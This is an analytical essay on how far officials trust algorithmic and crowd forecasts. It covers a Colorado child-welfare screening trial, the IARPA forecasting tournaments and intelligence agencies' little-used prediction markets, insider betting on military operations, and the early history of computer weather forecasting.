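The teams got these results without investigating more families or following the score. High-scoring families were hardly more likely than others to get a visit, whether or not the teams had the tool.

Workers had reasons not to visit every high-scoring family. A high score mostly reflects a long history with the agency, and in the previous year the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might add little. State law also requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history, and forbids one when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

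Still, workers with the tool seemed to choose better among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than those passed over by teams without the tool, although this difference was significant only at the looser 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when teams did not. The investigators had not seen the scores, so the difference probably reflects which families the teams sent them to.

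Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. When teams had the tool, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any number reminded teams to consider the family's past.

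### Whether the tool would do better alone

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. State law would not have allowed the tool to decide cases, so the trial had no group in which it did, and the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed.

The researchers simulated a rule under which the agency would have investigated the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores, the same share that workers investigated. Where the rule led to the same decision as the workers had made, the researchers used the outcome in the hospital records. For children whom the workers investigated but the rule would not have selected, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. This favours the tool, since some of those investigations presumably protected a child. For children whom the rule would have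 selected but the workers did not investigate, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the actual harm, and tried a range of values for that benefit. More than half had no hospital visits to prevent, so even a large benefit could lower the average only by a limited amount.

Workers using the tool did better than this best case for the tool alone, unless an investigation prevents an implausibly large amount of harm. Because the assumptions favour the tool, it would probably have done worse in practice. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that automation would have helped, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the workers were better. It also tests only one simple rule. A model that predicted which children would benefit from a visit, instead of which ones a court would remove, might do better.

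A second comparison from the Colorado trial is relevant to Allegheny's policy of investigating the highest scores by default. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, those in the control group later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When workers had the tool, the figure was 0.1, although this improvement was also not quite significant (p = 0.07). A default might have caught many endangered children when workers had no score, but workers who had the scores seem to have found most of those children themselves.

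Human judgment did better in this trial than in bail courts, where most judges also had extra information but used it badly. The Colorado workers knew exactly what the score left out and discussed each case as a group. Either condition could explain the difference, but the trial did not vary them.

### Why Oregon and California withdrew

The Associated Press reported in June 2022 that Oregon was dropping its screening algorithm. Rittenhouse and colleagues, summarising this coverage, write that the state's human services department acted after people raised concerns that the tool could disproportionately affect Black families. California's social services department had abandoned its plans for a similar tool before using it statewide, partly because of worries about racial equity. Rittenhouse and colleagues do not mention poor accuracy as a reason in either case.

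Poor accuracy seems to have contributed to some earlier withdrawals. Los Angeles County and Illinois both dropped tools from private companies after brief trials because error rates were high and outsiders could not see how the tools worked, according to Cheng and colleagues. Los Angeles later began introducing a model from the team that built Allegheny's. Good predictions would not, however, have answered the objection in Oregon and California, as the legitimacy view would lead one to expect. A model can rank children's risk well and still lead to investigations of a larger share of Black families, as the 71% and 51% in Allegheny show.

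Allegheny County faced similar criticism but kept its tool. It owned the model, published the list of variables, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethical review, and gave independent researchers access to its data and staff. It also disclosed the fault that had made the tool display wrong scores. When critics and designers found problems with the data or the predicted outcomes, the county could change the model without abandoning it. By April 2024 the tool was in its third version.

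The county used accuracy to defend the tool. Its ethical review described the tool as more accurate than any alternative, and the county suggested that not using it might therefore be unethical. But this claim was about the model's predictions, not the decisions workers made with it. The county's 2019 impact evaluation found that decisions to investigate had become more accurate, while decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. This mixed result is unlikely to have settled the argument by itself.

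The incentive view suggests another reason why California dropped its tool and Allegheny kept its own. California had not yet begun to rely on its planned tool, so giving it up caused little disruption. By mid-2022, Allegheny had used its tool for almost six years. If the county had dropped it and a child with a high score had later died, officials might have had to explain why they had ignored a warning.

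California's decision did not end the use of such tools there. Grimon and Mills (2026) list California, Colorado and Pennsylvania as states where counties have introduced them.

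## How accurate the forecasting tournaments' methods were

From 2011 to 2015, a US research agency ran tournaments that scored volunteers' forecasts of foreign events on hundreds of questions. Such forecasts are usually easier to check than child-welfare scores. A child-welfare agency's own decisions affect whether its predictions come true, but a volunteer who predicts a missile test does nothing to cause it. The tournament results became the main evidence that intelligence agencies should use crowd forecasts.

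The intelligence agencies had no comparable record of how accurate their ordinary analysis was. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, the agencies did not systematically score their estimates.

### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program in 2010. Five teams of researchers recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Every day, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known. IARPA wanted the teams to beat the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts by more than 50%.

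*The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* reports that four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which kept a large and devoted group. Some of its members spent dozens of hours a week on forecasts for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards.

The Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to figures quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives 60% for the first two years together and a 40% lead over the other teams. Its 60% figure is a comparison with the project's own untrained volunteers who worked alone, which may be why the figures differ.

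These percentages are reductions in the Brier score, which squares each error, so they look larger than the reduction in the typical gap between forecast and outcome. If a control group averages 0.20, a 60% improvement lowers the score to 0.08. The typical gap (the square root of the score) then falls from about 45 percentage points to 28, or by 37%. That is still a large gain over an average of many people's forecasts, which is usually hard to beat.

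### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project ran experiments inside the tournament to find out what made forecasts better. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. They also assigned some volunteers to online teams, whose members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

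In the second year, the project put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. The table gives average scores for individual forecasters that year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are on the two-sided scale, where always answering 50% earns 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
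|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained volunteers working alone were little more accurate than someone who always said 50%. The superforecasters' forecasts in the first week were about as accurate as the volunteers' forecasts in the last week, when much more was known.

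The superforecasters were chosen for one good year, and their scores did not slip the next year. A drop would have been expected, because a group chosen this way usually includes people who were merely lucky. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two tournament seasons, also found that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, found the same.

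It is less clear how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from talent. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they had better teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title, or superforecasters without it.

### Combining the forecasts

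The largest gain came from the way the project combined its volunteers' answers. Tetlock and colleagues credit the algorithm with an improvement of about 35% over a plain average. It gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%, a step called extremising. In simplified form, the calculation is

log-odds(P) = a × Σ wᵢ × log-odds(pᵢ)

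Here pᵢ is one person's probability, wᵢ is that person's weight (the weights add up to 1), and P is the final forecast. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The number a is greater than 1 and sets how far the algorithm moves the forecast away from 50%.

Suppose three equally weighted people answer 60%, 70% and 80%. With a = 1, the formula gives about 71%. With a = 2.6, it gives about 91%, which is higher than any of the three answers. The government's case study describes an adjustment of about this size, from 70% to 90%.

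Extremising can help because forecasters often hold different evidence. If one has noticed troop movements and another has read a worrying speech, each may cautiously say 70%, but someone who knew both facts would be more confident. If everyone has read the same article, there is no extra evidence to combine, and extremising only exaggerates their confidence. Moving a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 80% of the time. The project could set a sensible value of a because it had a long series of scored forecasts to test it on.

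### The analysts' own market

US intelligence analysts also had a crowd forecasting system, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified network in 2010. Participants traded in points because real money might have created conflicts of interest. Samotin and colleagues report that the market received an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of about 44 each. Its funding ended in 2020.

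Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from the 2013–14 season. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Unlike the analysts, the project's forecasters had no access to classified information.

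The volunteers and the analysts used different methods, so the volunteers' better results don't by themselves show that they were better forecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), looked at Goldstein's other results. The analysts' classified market had an average error score of 0.23, and the project's best method had 0.15. But when the volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteers did better only when the algorithm weighted and extremised their answers. Goldstein's study did not apply the same algorithm to the analysts' forecasts, which might have improved just as much.

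Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, which tends to make the winner look more accurate than it is. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so this probably matters little.

The classified market may have been easy to beat. Markets work best with many active traders, and only people with security clearances could join this one. Those traders were also not necessarily specialists in the subjects they traded on. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in a comment on the Arb review that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble.

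### Where "30% better" came from

Goldstein's finding is often confused with a stronger claim, that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. David Ignatius reported a version of this claim in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. He wrote that, according to an unnamed participant in the project, its top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average" for analysts who could read intercepts.

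That figure can't have come from Goldstein's finished comparison because, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen results from the previous season, but they don't know. Ruhl says that someone leaked the results and that the intelligence agencies never denied them.

Later writers cited Goldstein's study as evidence that superforecasters beat analysts. A 2017 paper by Mellers and others put the lead at 30%, and *Superforecasters*, a 2021 paper by Karvetski for Good Judgment, put it at "over 30%". But Goldstein had compared the analysts' market with a pool of superforecasters and many more ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler now say that Good Judgment has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and that imprecise wording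 on its website added to the confusion.

A well-combined poll of outsiders without access to secret information did about a third better than a prediction market of insiders who had access. Much of the advantage probably came from the algorithm that combined the forecasts. This matters to an official deciding whether to adopt the method, because an agency could use the algorithm with its own staff.

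### Comparing a market with written reports

Analysts usually express their forecasts in written reports, often without numbers, so researchers cannot score them directly.

Stastny and Lehner tried to get around this in a 2018 study. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each written by experts from several agencies, into questions for the classified market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports gave their own forecasts, then read the reports and stated the probability that each seemed to imply.

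The market's probabilities were off by an average of 30 percentage points and those inferred from the reports by 42. The market's forecasts could draw on more recent news, since the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the gap in accuracy was no larger after longer delays, and the market was still more accurate when the readers adjusted their answers for recent events.

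Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, argued that the study had mostly measured the readers. Their own forecasts correlated strongly with the probabilities they attributed to the reports (r = 0.52), and readers who forecast well themselves also made the reports look accurate. Mandel compared average Brier scores, on the one-sided scale:

| Source of forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
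| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Analysts working alone had therefore done about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

In their reply, Lehner and Stastny pointed out that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even if neither influences the other. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast will produce two similar lists, because both have higher temperatures in summer. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's inferred probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from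 the same reader. They concluded that readers' own views accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

They also argued that a report has no hidden "true" probability, so the accuracy of a report that uses a phrase like "fair chance" depends on what readers take the phrase to mean. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to measure what policymakers learn from reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more, so two officials could have formed very different expectations from the same report.

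The reply weakens Mandel's charge of bias but does not explain why the readers' own forecasts matched the market's. The study is good evidence that the market's probabilities were clearer and more accurate than those readers could extract from the reports, but weak evidence that its forecasts reflected more knowledge than a capable analyst's would have if the analyst had been asked for a number.

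### Canada's scored forecasts

Canadian intelligence analysts have assigned numerical probabilities to their forecasts, which lets researchers score them without guessing what words like "likely" meant. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored such forecasts in a 2014 study and found them well calibrated.

Stastny and Lehner compare their American results with those of this Canadian study using a calibration index, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.016, the American market 0.047 and the American reports 0.097. Their square roots give typical gaps of about 13, 22 and 31 percentage points. The probabilities from both American sources were generally too high. Of 15 events with a market probability of around 70%, only four occurred.

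The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and Stastny and Lehner thought theirs were unusually hard. It can't show whether a crowd would have beaten the Canadian analysts, but it is evidence against the idea that professionals inevitably forecast badly.

The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel suggests that pressure to answer for their forecasts may explain this. That would fit the incentive view, since a 70% forecast that turns out wrong is easier to defend than a 95% one. Extremising could correct this caution, so an agency that scores its forecasts could improve them without recruiting outsiders. Canada continued to collect data on its forecasts' accuracy, and *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) reviews about a decade of the work.

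### Which questions the record covers

The tournaments provide strong evidence of how accurate their methods are on precisely worded questions that news reports or official data can settle within months. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for longer than 418. Good results on these questions don't show that the same methods can predict a country's politics ten years ahead or answer questions too vague to score.

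Some people doubt that a one-off event can have a meaningful probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, traces this objection to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. The tournaments gave a practical answer by showing that, over a long series of questions, one person's 70% forecasts were more reliable than another's.

Even good forecasters missed some important events. In September 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in the past, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, equivalent to having given the event a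 steady 15% chance, and did worse than untrained people working alone. An official who had relied on the initial 20% forecast would have been surprised, though it was not necessarily a bad forecast.

Forecasts of complete certainty deserved particular caution. When volunteers gave an answer a 100% chance, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

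A crowd's probability also doesn't explain why something might happen, as a good report does. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one a report implied 37 times, and the new forecast was more accurate in 32 of those cases. The readers had apparently learned something from the reports' explanations that the reports' forecasts didn't reflect.

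## Why intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts

American intelligence agencies supported crowd forecasting for a decade but hardly ever quoted the forecasts. This is hard to reconcile with the record view, that people trust forecasts they know to have been accurate, unless the people who wrote and read intelligence reports never learned how accurate these were. Interviews with some of them suggest that many had not, but that this only partly explains why the forecasts were so rarely quoted.

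### The market that closed in a day

The first attempt failed before anyone could score its forecasts. After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, developed the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded futures on geopolitical events. It closed in July 2003, a day after it was unveiled. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* attributes the closure to a congressional and public backlash against "betting on death", not to any weakness in the analysis.

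The legitimacy view easily explains this. The critics objected to the government running such a market at all, so evidence of accuracy would not have satisfied them. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence nevertheless kept studying prediction markets, and concluded that they could counter analysts' tendency to drift towards consensus.

### A market without an owner

The analysts' own classified market paid only in points and avoided the features that had caused the outcry, but no office was willing to run it permanently. According to Samotin and colleagues, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took charge of the market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped to launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that operating a finished system was not their job. On its *About Us* page, IARPA still states that it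 "does not have an operational mission". The market's funding ran out in 2020.

Other forecasting programs had met the same difficulty. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) uses the Pentagon's phrase "valley of death" for the gap between researchers, who stop funding a method once it works, and agencies, which want a more mature product before they buy it. The paper lists 14 American government forecasting programs begun since 1994, only two of which were still running by 2022. Many were research projects with a planned end, but few produced anything that analysts used every day. One of the two still running was INFER, a new crowd platform from the same National Intelligence Council that had given up the old market.

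One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the classified market 10 to 20 times in total. That is at most one citation for every 9,500 forecasts the market collected. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include results from the tournament's prediction polls in a report, although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training to analysts. Many analysts took part in the market because they enjoyed it, the same interviewee said, but they did not use the results in their own writing. This may be partly because the market's output was hard to cite in the way that the rules for documenting a judgment require.

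### Twenty-five interviews

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals for half an hour each between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs from regional analyst to national security adviser. The researchers started with five possible explanations from earlier research and recorded which ones each person's answers supported.

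| Explanation | Interviewees citing it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers cannot act on a numerical probability |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and their readers have not seen the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time for a new platform |
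| Opacity | 2 (8%) | People distrust an unfamiliar method |

The answers about bureaucratic politics fit the incentive view. One interviewee said that a prediction market gives a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on expertise. Another suspected that mid-level officials feared forecasts that "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". A third thought that analysts dread being second-guessed, and that only a disaster on the scale of 9/11 makes agencies look for new methods. All three were describing colleagues, so their answers are evidence of what insiders believe about each other's motives.

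The comments of the 12 people who mentioned accuracy give the record view some support. One former user of intelligence said that most readers found percentages too "squishy" to act on. An analyst said he had ignored the platforms because he "truly did not know it was valuable at all." He had assumed the forecasters were bored staff without a proper job. Unlike the participants in the algorithm aversion experiments, who had watched a model fail, he had not seen the market fail.

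Another interviewee thought that the agencies had tried too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made the results widely known. But the market ran for five more years after the book came out in 2015, and no agency took it on permanently. When Samotin and colleagues asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know how the method worked or who was in the crowd. The researchers mention only one who asked for the track record. Another interviewee predicted that a few stories about forecasts that had changed a senior official's decision would persuade more analysts than any rigorous study.

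### How far to trust the percentages

With 25 interviewees, the gap between 60% and 48% is three people. Samotin and colleagues report that this gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.48), so the order of the top three explanations is uncertain. There is much stronger evidence that those three rank above the bottom two.

The researchers coded the interviews generously. They counted an answer towards an explanation if any of them thought it relevant, and the average interviewee counted towards 1.8 of the five explanations. The categories also overlap. Many of the people counted under "lack of interest" said that forecasting needed a powerful sponsor, which could equally be about office politics.

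The main question may have affected the results more than the coding did. The researchers asked for the best way to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent, a question that naturally leads people to talk about budgets, offices and sponsors. The same people might have answered differently if asked why they had left a particular forecast out of a particular report.

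Most of the interviewees were also either the researchers' own contacts, often people with some past connection to forecasting projects, or colleagues those contacts suggested. Samotin and colleagues accept that the group probably does not represent intelligence professionals in general, but cannot say in which direction this skewed the answers. It may plausibly have led more interviewees to blame ignorance, because people who like a method tend to assume that others would like it too if they knew the facts. The figures for difficulty and opacity may be low because officials who hardly used the forecasts had little chance to find them confusing.

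The 48% therefore only partly supports the record view. Nearly half of a well-informed group believed that ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy had limited their use, but interviews can't show whether analysts would have relied on the forecasts after seeing the scores.

### The case for ignoring the forecasts

In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, former Good Judgment Project member mwstory considers much of the emphasis on these three explanations self-serving. In mwstory's view, forecasters prefer to blame politics and ignorance when the real problem is that they answer the wrong questions. mwstory usually advises organisations against running their own tournaments, even when their leaders are keen.

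Forecasting tournaments are games, and players want clear rules, which favours questions such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a given date. Leaders want to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. These two kinds of question overlap only a little, so question writers have to give up usefulness to keep the players happy. A crowd also can't answer a question until somebody thinks of it, so a platform that only answers questions cannot warn of a danger nobody has imagined.

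Several interviewees made similar points. One said that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another argued that high-stakes choices rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The difference matters only to an official whose cut-off for acting lies between the two. An ambassador who would send embassy families home at a 10% risk of a coup, for example, would do so at either 20% or 40%.

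A probability without reasons is also hard to act on. To prevent a coup that has a 40% chance of happening, an official needs to know whether the danger comes from unpaid soldiers or a disputed election. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, which neither the market nor the tournament systematically compiled. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers often improved their forecasts by reading such explanations.

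The discretion view's argument from goals is the best defence of the officials who ignored the forecasts. They could have accepted all of the crowd's accuracy scores and still found that the forecasts didn't help them make decisions.

Some of mwstory's other objections matter less for a large government. A tournament costs at least six figures, which is little for a national intelligence service. Few people enjoy forecasting, but mwstory concedes that an employer of 100,000 needs only about a hundred enthusiasts. The writer also has an alternative to promote, the Swift Centre, where forecasters with good records choose their own sub-questions on a broad topic and explain their thinking in writing.

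Better questions would partly answer the main objection. Interviewees suggested drawing them from the National Security Strategy or from the National Security Council's requests, and mixing broad questions with narrow ones. Several narrow questions can help answer a broad one. Nobody can score "how worried should we be about North Korea?", but forecasts of a missile test, a border clash and a resumption of talks would together give an official some idea of the answer. On precision, Samotin and colleagues cite research showing that even the difference between 30% and 35% carries reliable information, and experiments in which such details changed national security professionals' decisions.

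Written reports also contain forecasts, but vaguer ones. Since 2015 the agencies' analytic standards have defined "likely" as anything from 55% to 80%. Most of the officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed said they would prefer percentages. When they were asked what "moderately likely" meant, most of their answers fell between 50% and 75%. Their preference for percentages seems to contradict the complaint that decision-makers have no interest in numbers, but it is probably not independent evidence. Both papers rest on 25 interviews, Horowitz worked on both, and one quotation appears in nearly identical words in each. An official can also prefer a number to a vague phrase without expecting either to change much.

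### A sponsor or a duty to cite

Most interviewees who complained about a lack of interest thought one or two senior people could fix it. If an important reader started asking to see "the crowdsource box", analysts would fill it in. One interviewee proposed putting some crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want the same prominence for their work. If the incentive explanation is right, this kind of senior attention should increase use even if the forecasts became no more accurate.

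A stronger measure would require analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of interviewees supported this. Supporters hoped it would keep dissent visible as a report passed up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality or resent the platform more. Ciocca and colleagues describe less enthusiasm among officials, who wanted analysts to explain disagreements but worried about rigid rules on including forecasts. Both sides could cite Kentucky's bail law, which changed what judges ordered, although the rise in releases did not last.

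A proposal from the research organisation RAND would disrupt the agencies less. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) presents forecasting as a supporting part of the structured techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which analysts challenge a plan or judgment from an opponent's point of view. For example, an analyst who had sketched three futures for a country might write a checkable question about each and assign it a probability.

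This approach has a good chance of getting past bureaucratic obstacles, since it needs no new office and does not set a crowd of amateurs against the experts. But it could lose much of the tournaments' accuracy, because the largest gain came from combining many people's forecasts, and an analyst working through scenarios alone would not do that. Agencies would also have no record of how accurate the analyst's probabilities were unless somebody scored them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes keeping the crowd, through a system in which agencies pool their forecasts and can quickly see where they disagree.

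### Platforms in other countries

Britain built something close to what the American interviewees asked for. Its forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020 under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office was well placed to run it because it leads on analytic methods. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the site's first year, on subjects from an invasion of Taiwan to covid rates. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. About 200 took part regularly each month.

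Ciocca and colleagues cited the platform in 2022 as proof that an intelligence service could make crowd forecasting work. The journalist Sasha Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that it has since closed, although the work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. If Ingber is right, having an owner was not enough to keep the platform going. But a platform can close for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a budget cut. Its participation figures, like the American market's, are also little evidence of reliance, because they count the people who made forecasts, not the reports or decisions that used them.

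In Sweden's Glimt, Ukrainian officials pose questions and members of the public answer them. Adam Siegel, whose company wrote software for the American classified market, told Ingber that some of the results go into Ukraine's analysis of open sources. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a think tank, runs workshops where officials begin with a broad question, such as what NATO's eastern flank will look like. They then choose indicators that would show which way events are moving, and these become questions on a forecasting site. Both designs address mwstory's complaint because the people who need the answers help to set the questions. There is still little evidence that either design influences decisions, and the evidence for Glimt comes from Siegel, who sells forecasting software.

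### Betting on secret plans

Of the 18 interviewees who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, half wanted any future American platform to be entirely unclassified, and another third wanted both an unclassified platform and a classified one. One of the few who disagreed feared leaks, and events in 2026 made that fear look reasonable, at least for public markets that pay real money.

On 3 January, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department later charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army soldier, over bets on the operation at Polymarket, a large public prediction market (*U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*). Polymarket had reported the trades to the government. When the trial opened in December, prosecutors said that Van Dyke had turned $32,000 into more than $400,000 (ABC News, *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information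 to bet on Maduro's capture*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told the jury that he had used no secret information and had placed the bets before anyone gave the order.

In February, Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified intelligence to bet on the timing of Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*. More arrests followed. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports that an air force officer in an earlier case claimed the entire air force was gambling. In August, NEWSru.co.il (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that American authorities were preparing to charge a serviceman suspected of making over a million dollars.

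The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that such trades are markets "working as designed", since a price becomes accurate by absorbing what traders know. For example, if Van Dyke held his contracts until they paid out, he paid an average of about seven cents for each dollar he received, so other traders had thought the events very unlikely. A buyer who knew better would have pushed the price towards the truth, and anyone watching, including Maduro's government, could have seen it move. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found that large traders copy the positions of accounts that appear to belong to insiders, which makes the signal stronger.

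None of this counts against polling outsiders who have no secrets, or against a market like the agencies' own, where cleared staff used secret knowledge on a secret network to win points. But the objection that ended the Policy Analysis Market is now stronger, because a soldier who has bet money on a raid has a personal stake in when it happens. Politicians may not distinguish between kinds of market, just as they didn't in 2003. So far their demands have been narrower. Congressman Eugene Vindman's office announced a bipartisan letter asking the Pentagon to ban military personnel from betting on national security events.

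Some in the military have wanted to use the public markets. The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* mentions a 2025 military intelligence bulletin in favour of adding Polymarket data to threat assessments. Such prices would give analysts a continuous public record to check, which most of them never had with the classified market. But Siegel told Ingber that America's adversaries are almost certainly trying to exploit these markets to sow confusion. An analyst who saw the price of a bet on a strike jump overnight would have to work out whether the cause was news, a leak or a hostile government's money.

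## How computer weather forecasts won the trust of officials

Almost everyone has some idea of how often the weather forecast is right, whereas few analysts learned how accurate the crowd forecasts were. Governors and emergency managers act on the weather forecast even when acting is expensive, as the road closures of February 2026 show. Officials had much less reason to do so in the early years of computer forecasting. The first routine computer forecasts, in 1955, were of no use to forecasters, and in 1979 the models failed to predict a storm that buried Washington in snow.

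### How a computer forecasts the weather

Numerical weather prediction uses physics to calculate future weather. Weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites measure the atmosphere. A computer combines the measurements into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, then uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how that state will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches tomorrow or next week. By 2015, computers were solving the equations at about half a billion points for every time step (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*). Some clouds and gusts are small enough to fall between the points, so the model approximates their effects.

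Measurements are sparse and imperfect, so the computer does not simply adopt them as its starting state. It begins with its own latest short forecast and corrects that towards the observations, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. For a single temperature, with independent errors, the rule is

best estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

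Here σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the forecast is 0°C and is typically off by 2°C, while the thermometer reads 3°C and is typically off by 1°C. Then K is 4/5, and the best estimate is 2.4°C. Real systems make such corrections for millions of values at once and keep the results physically consistent.

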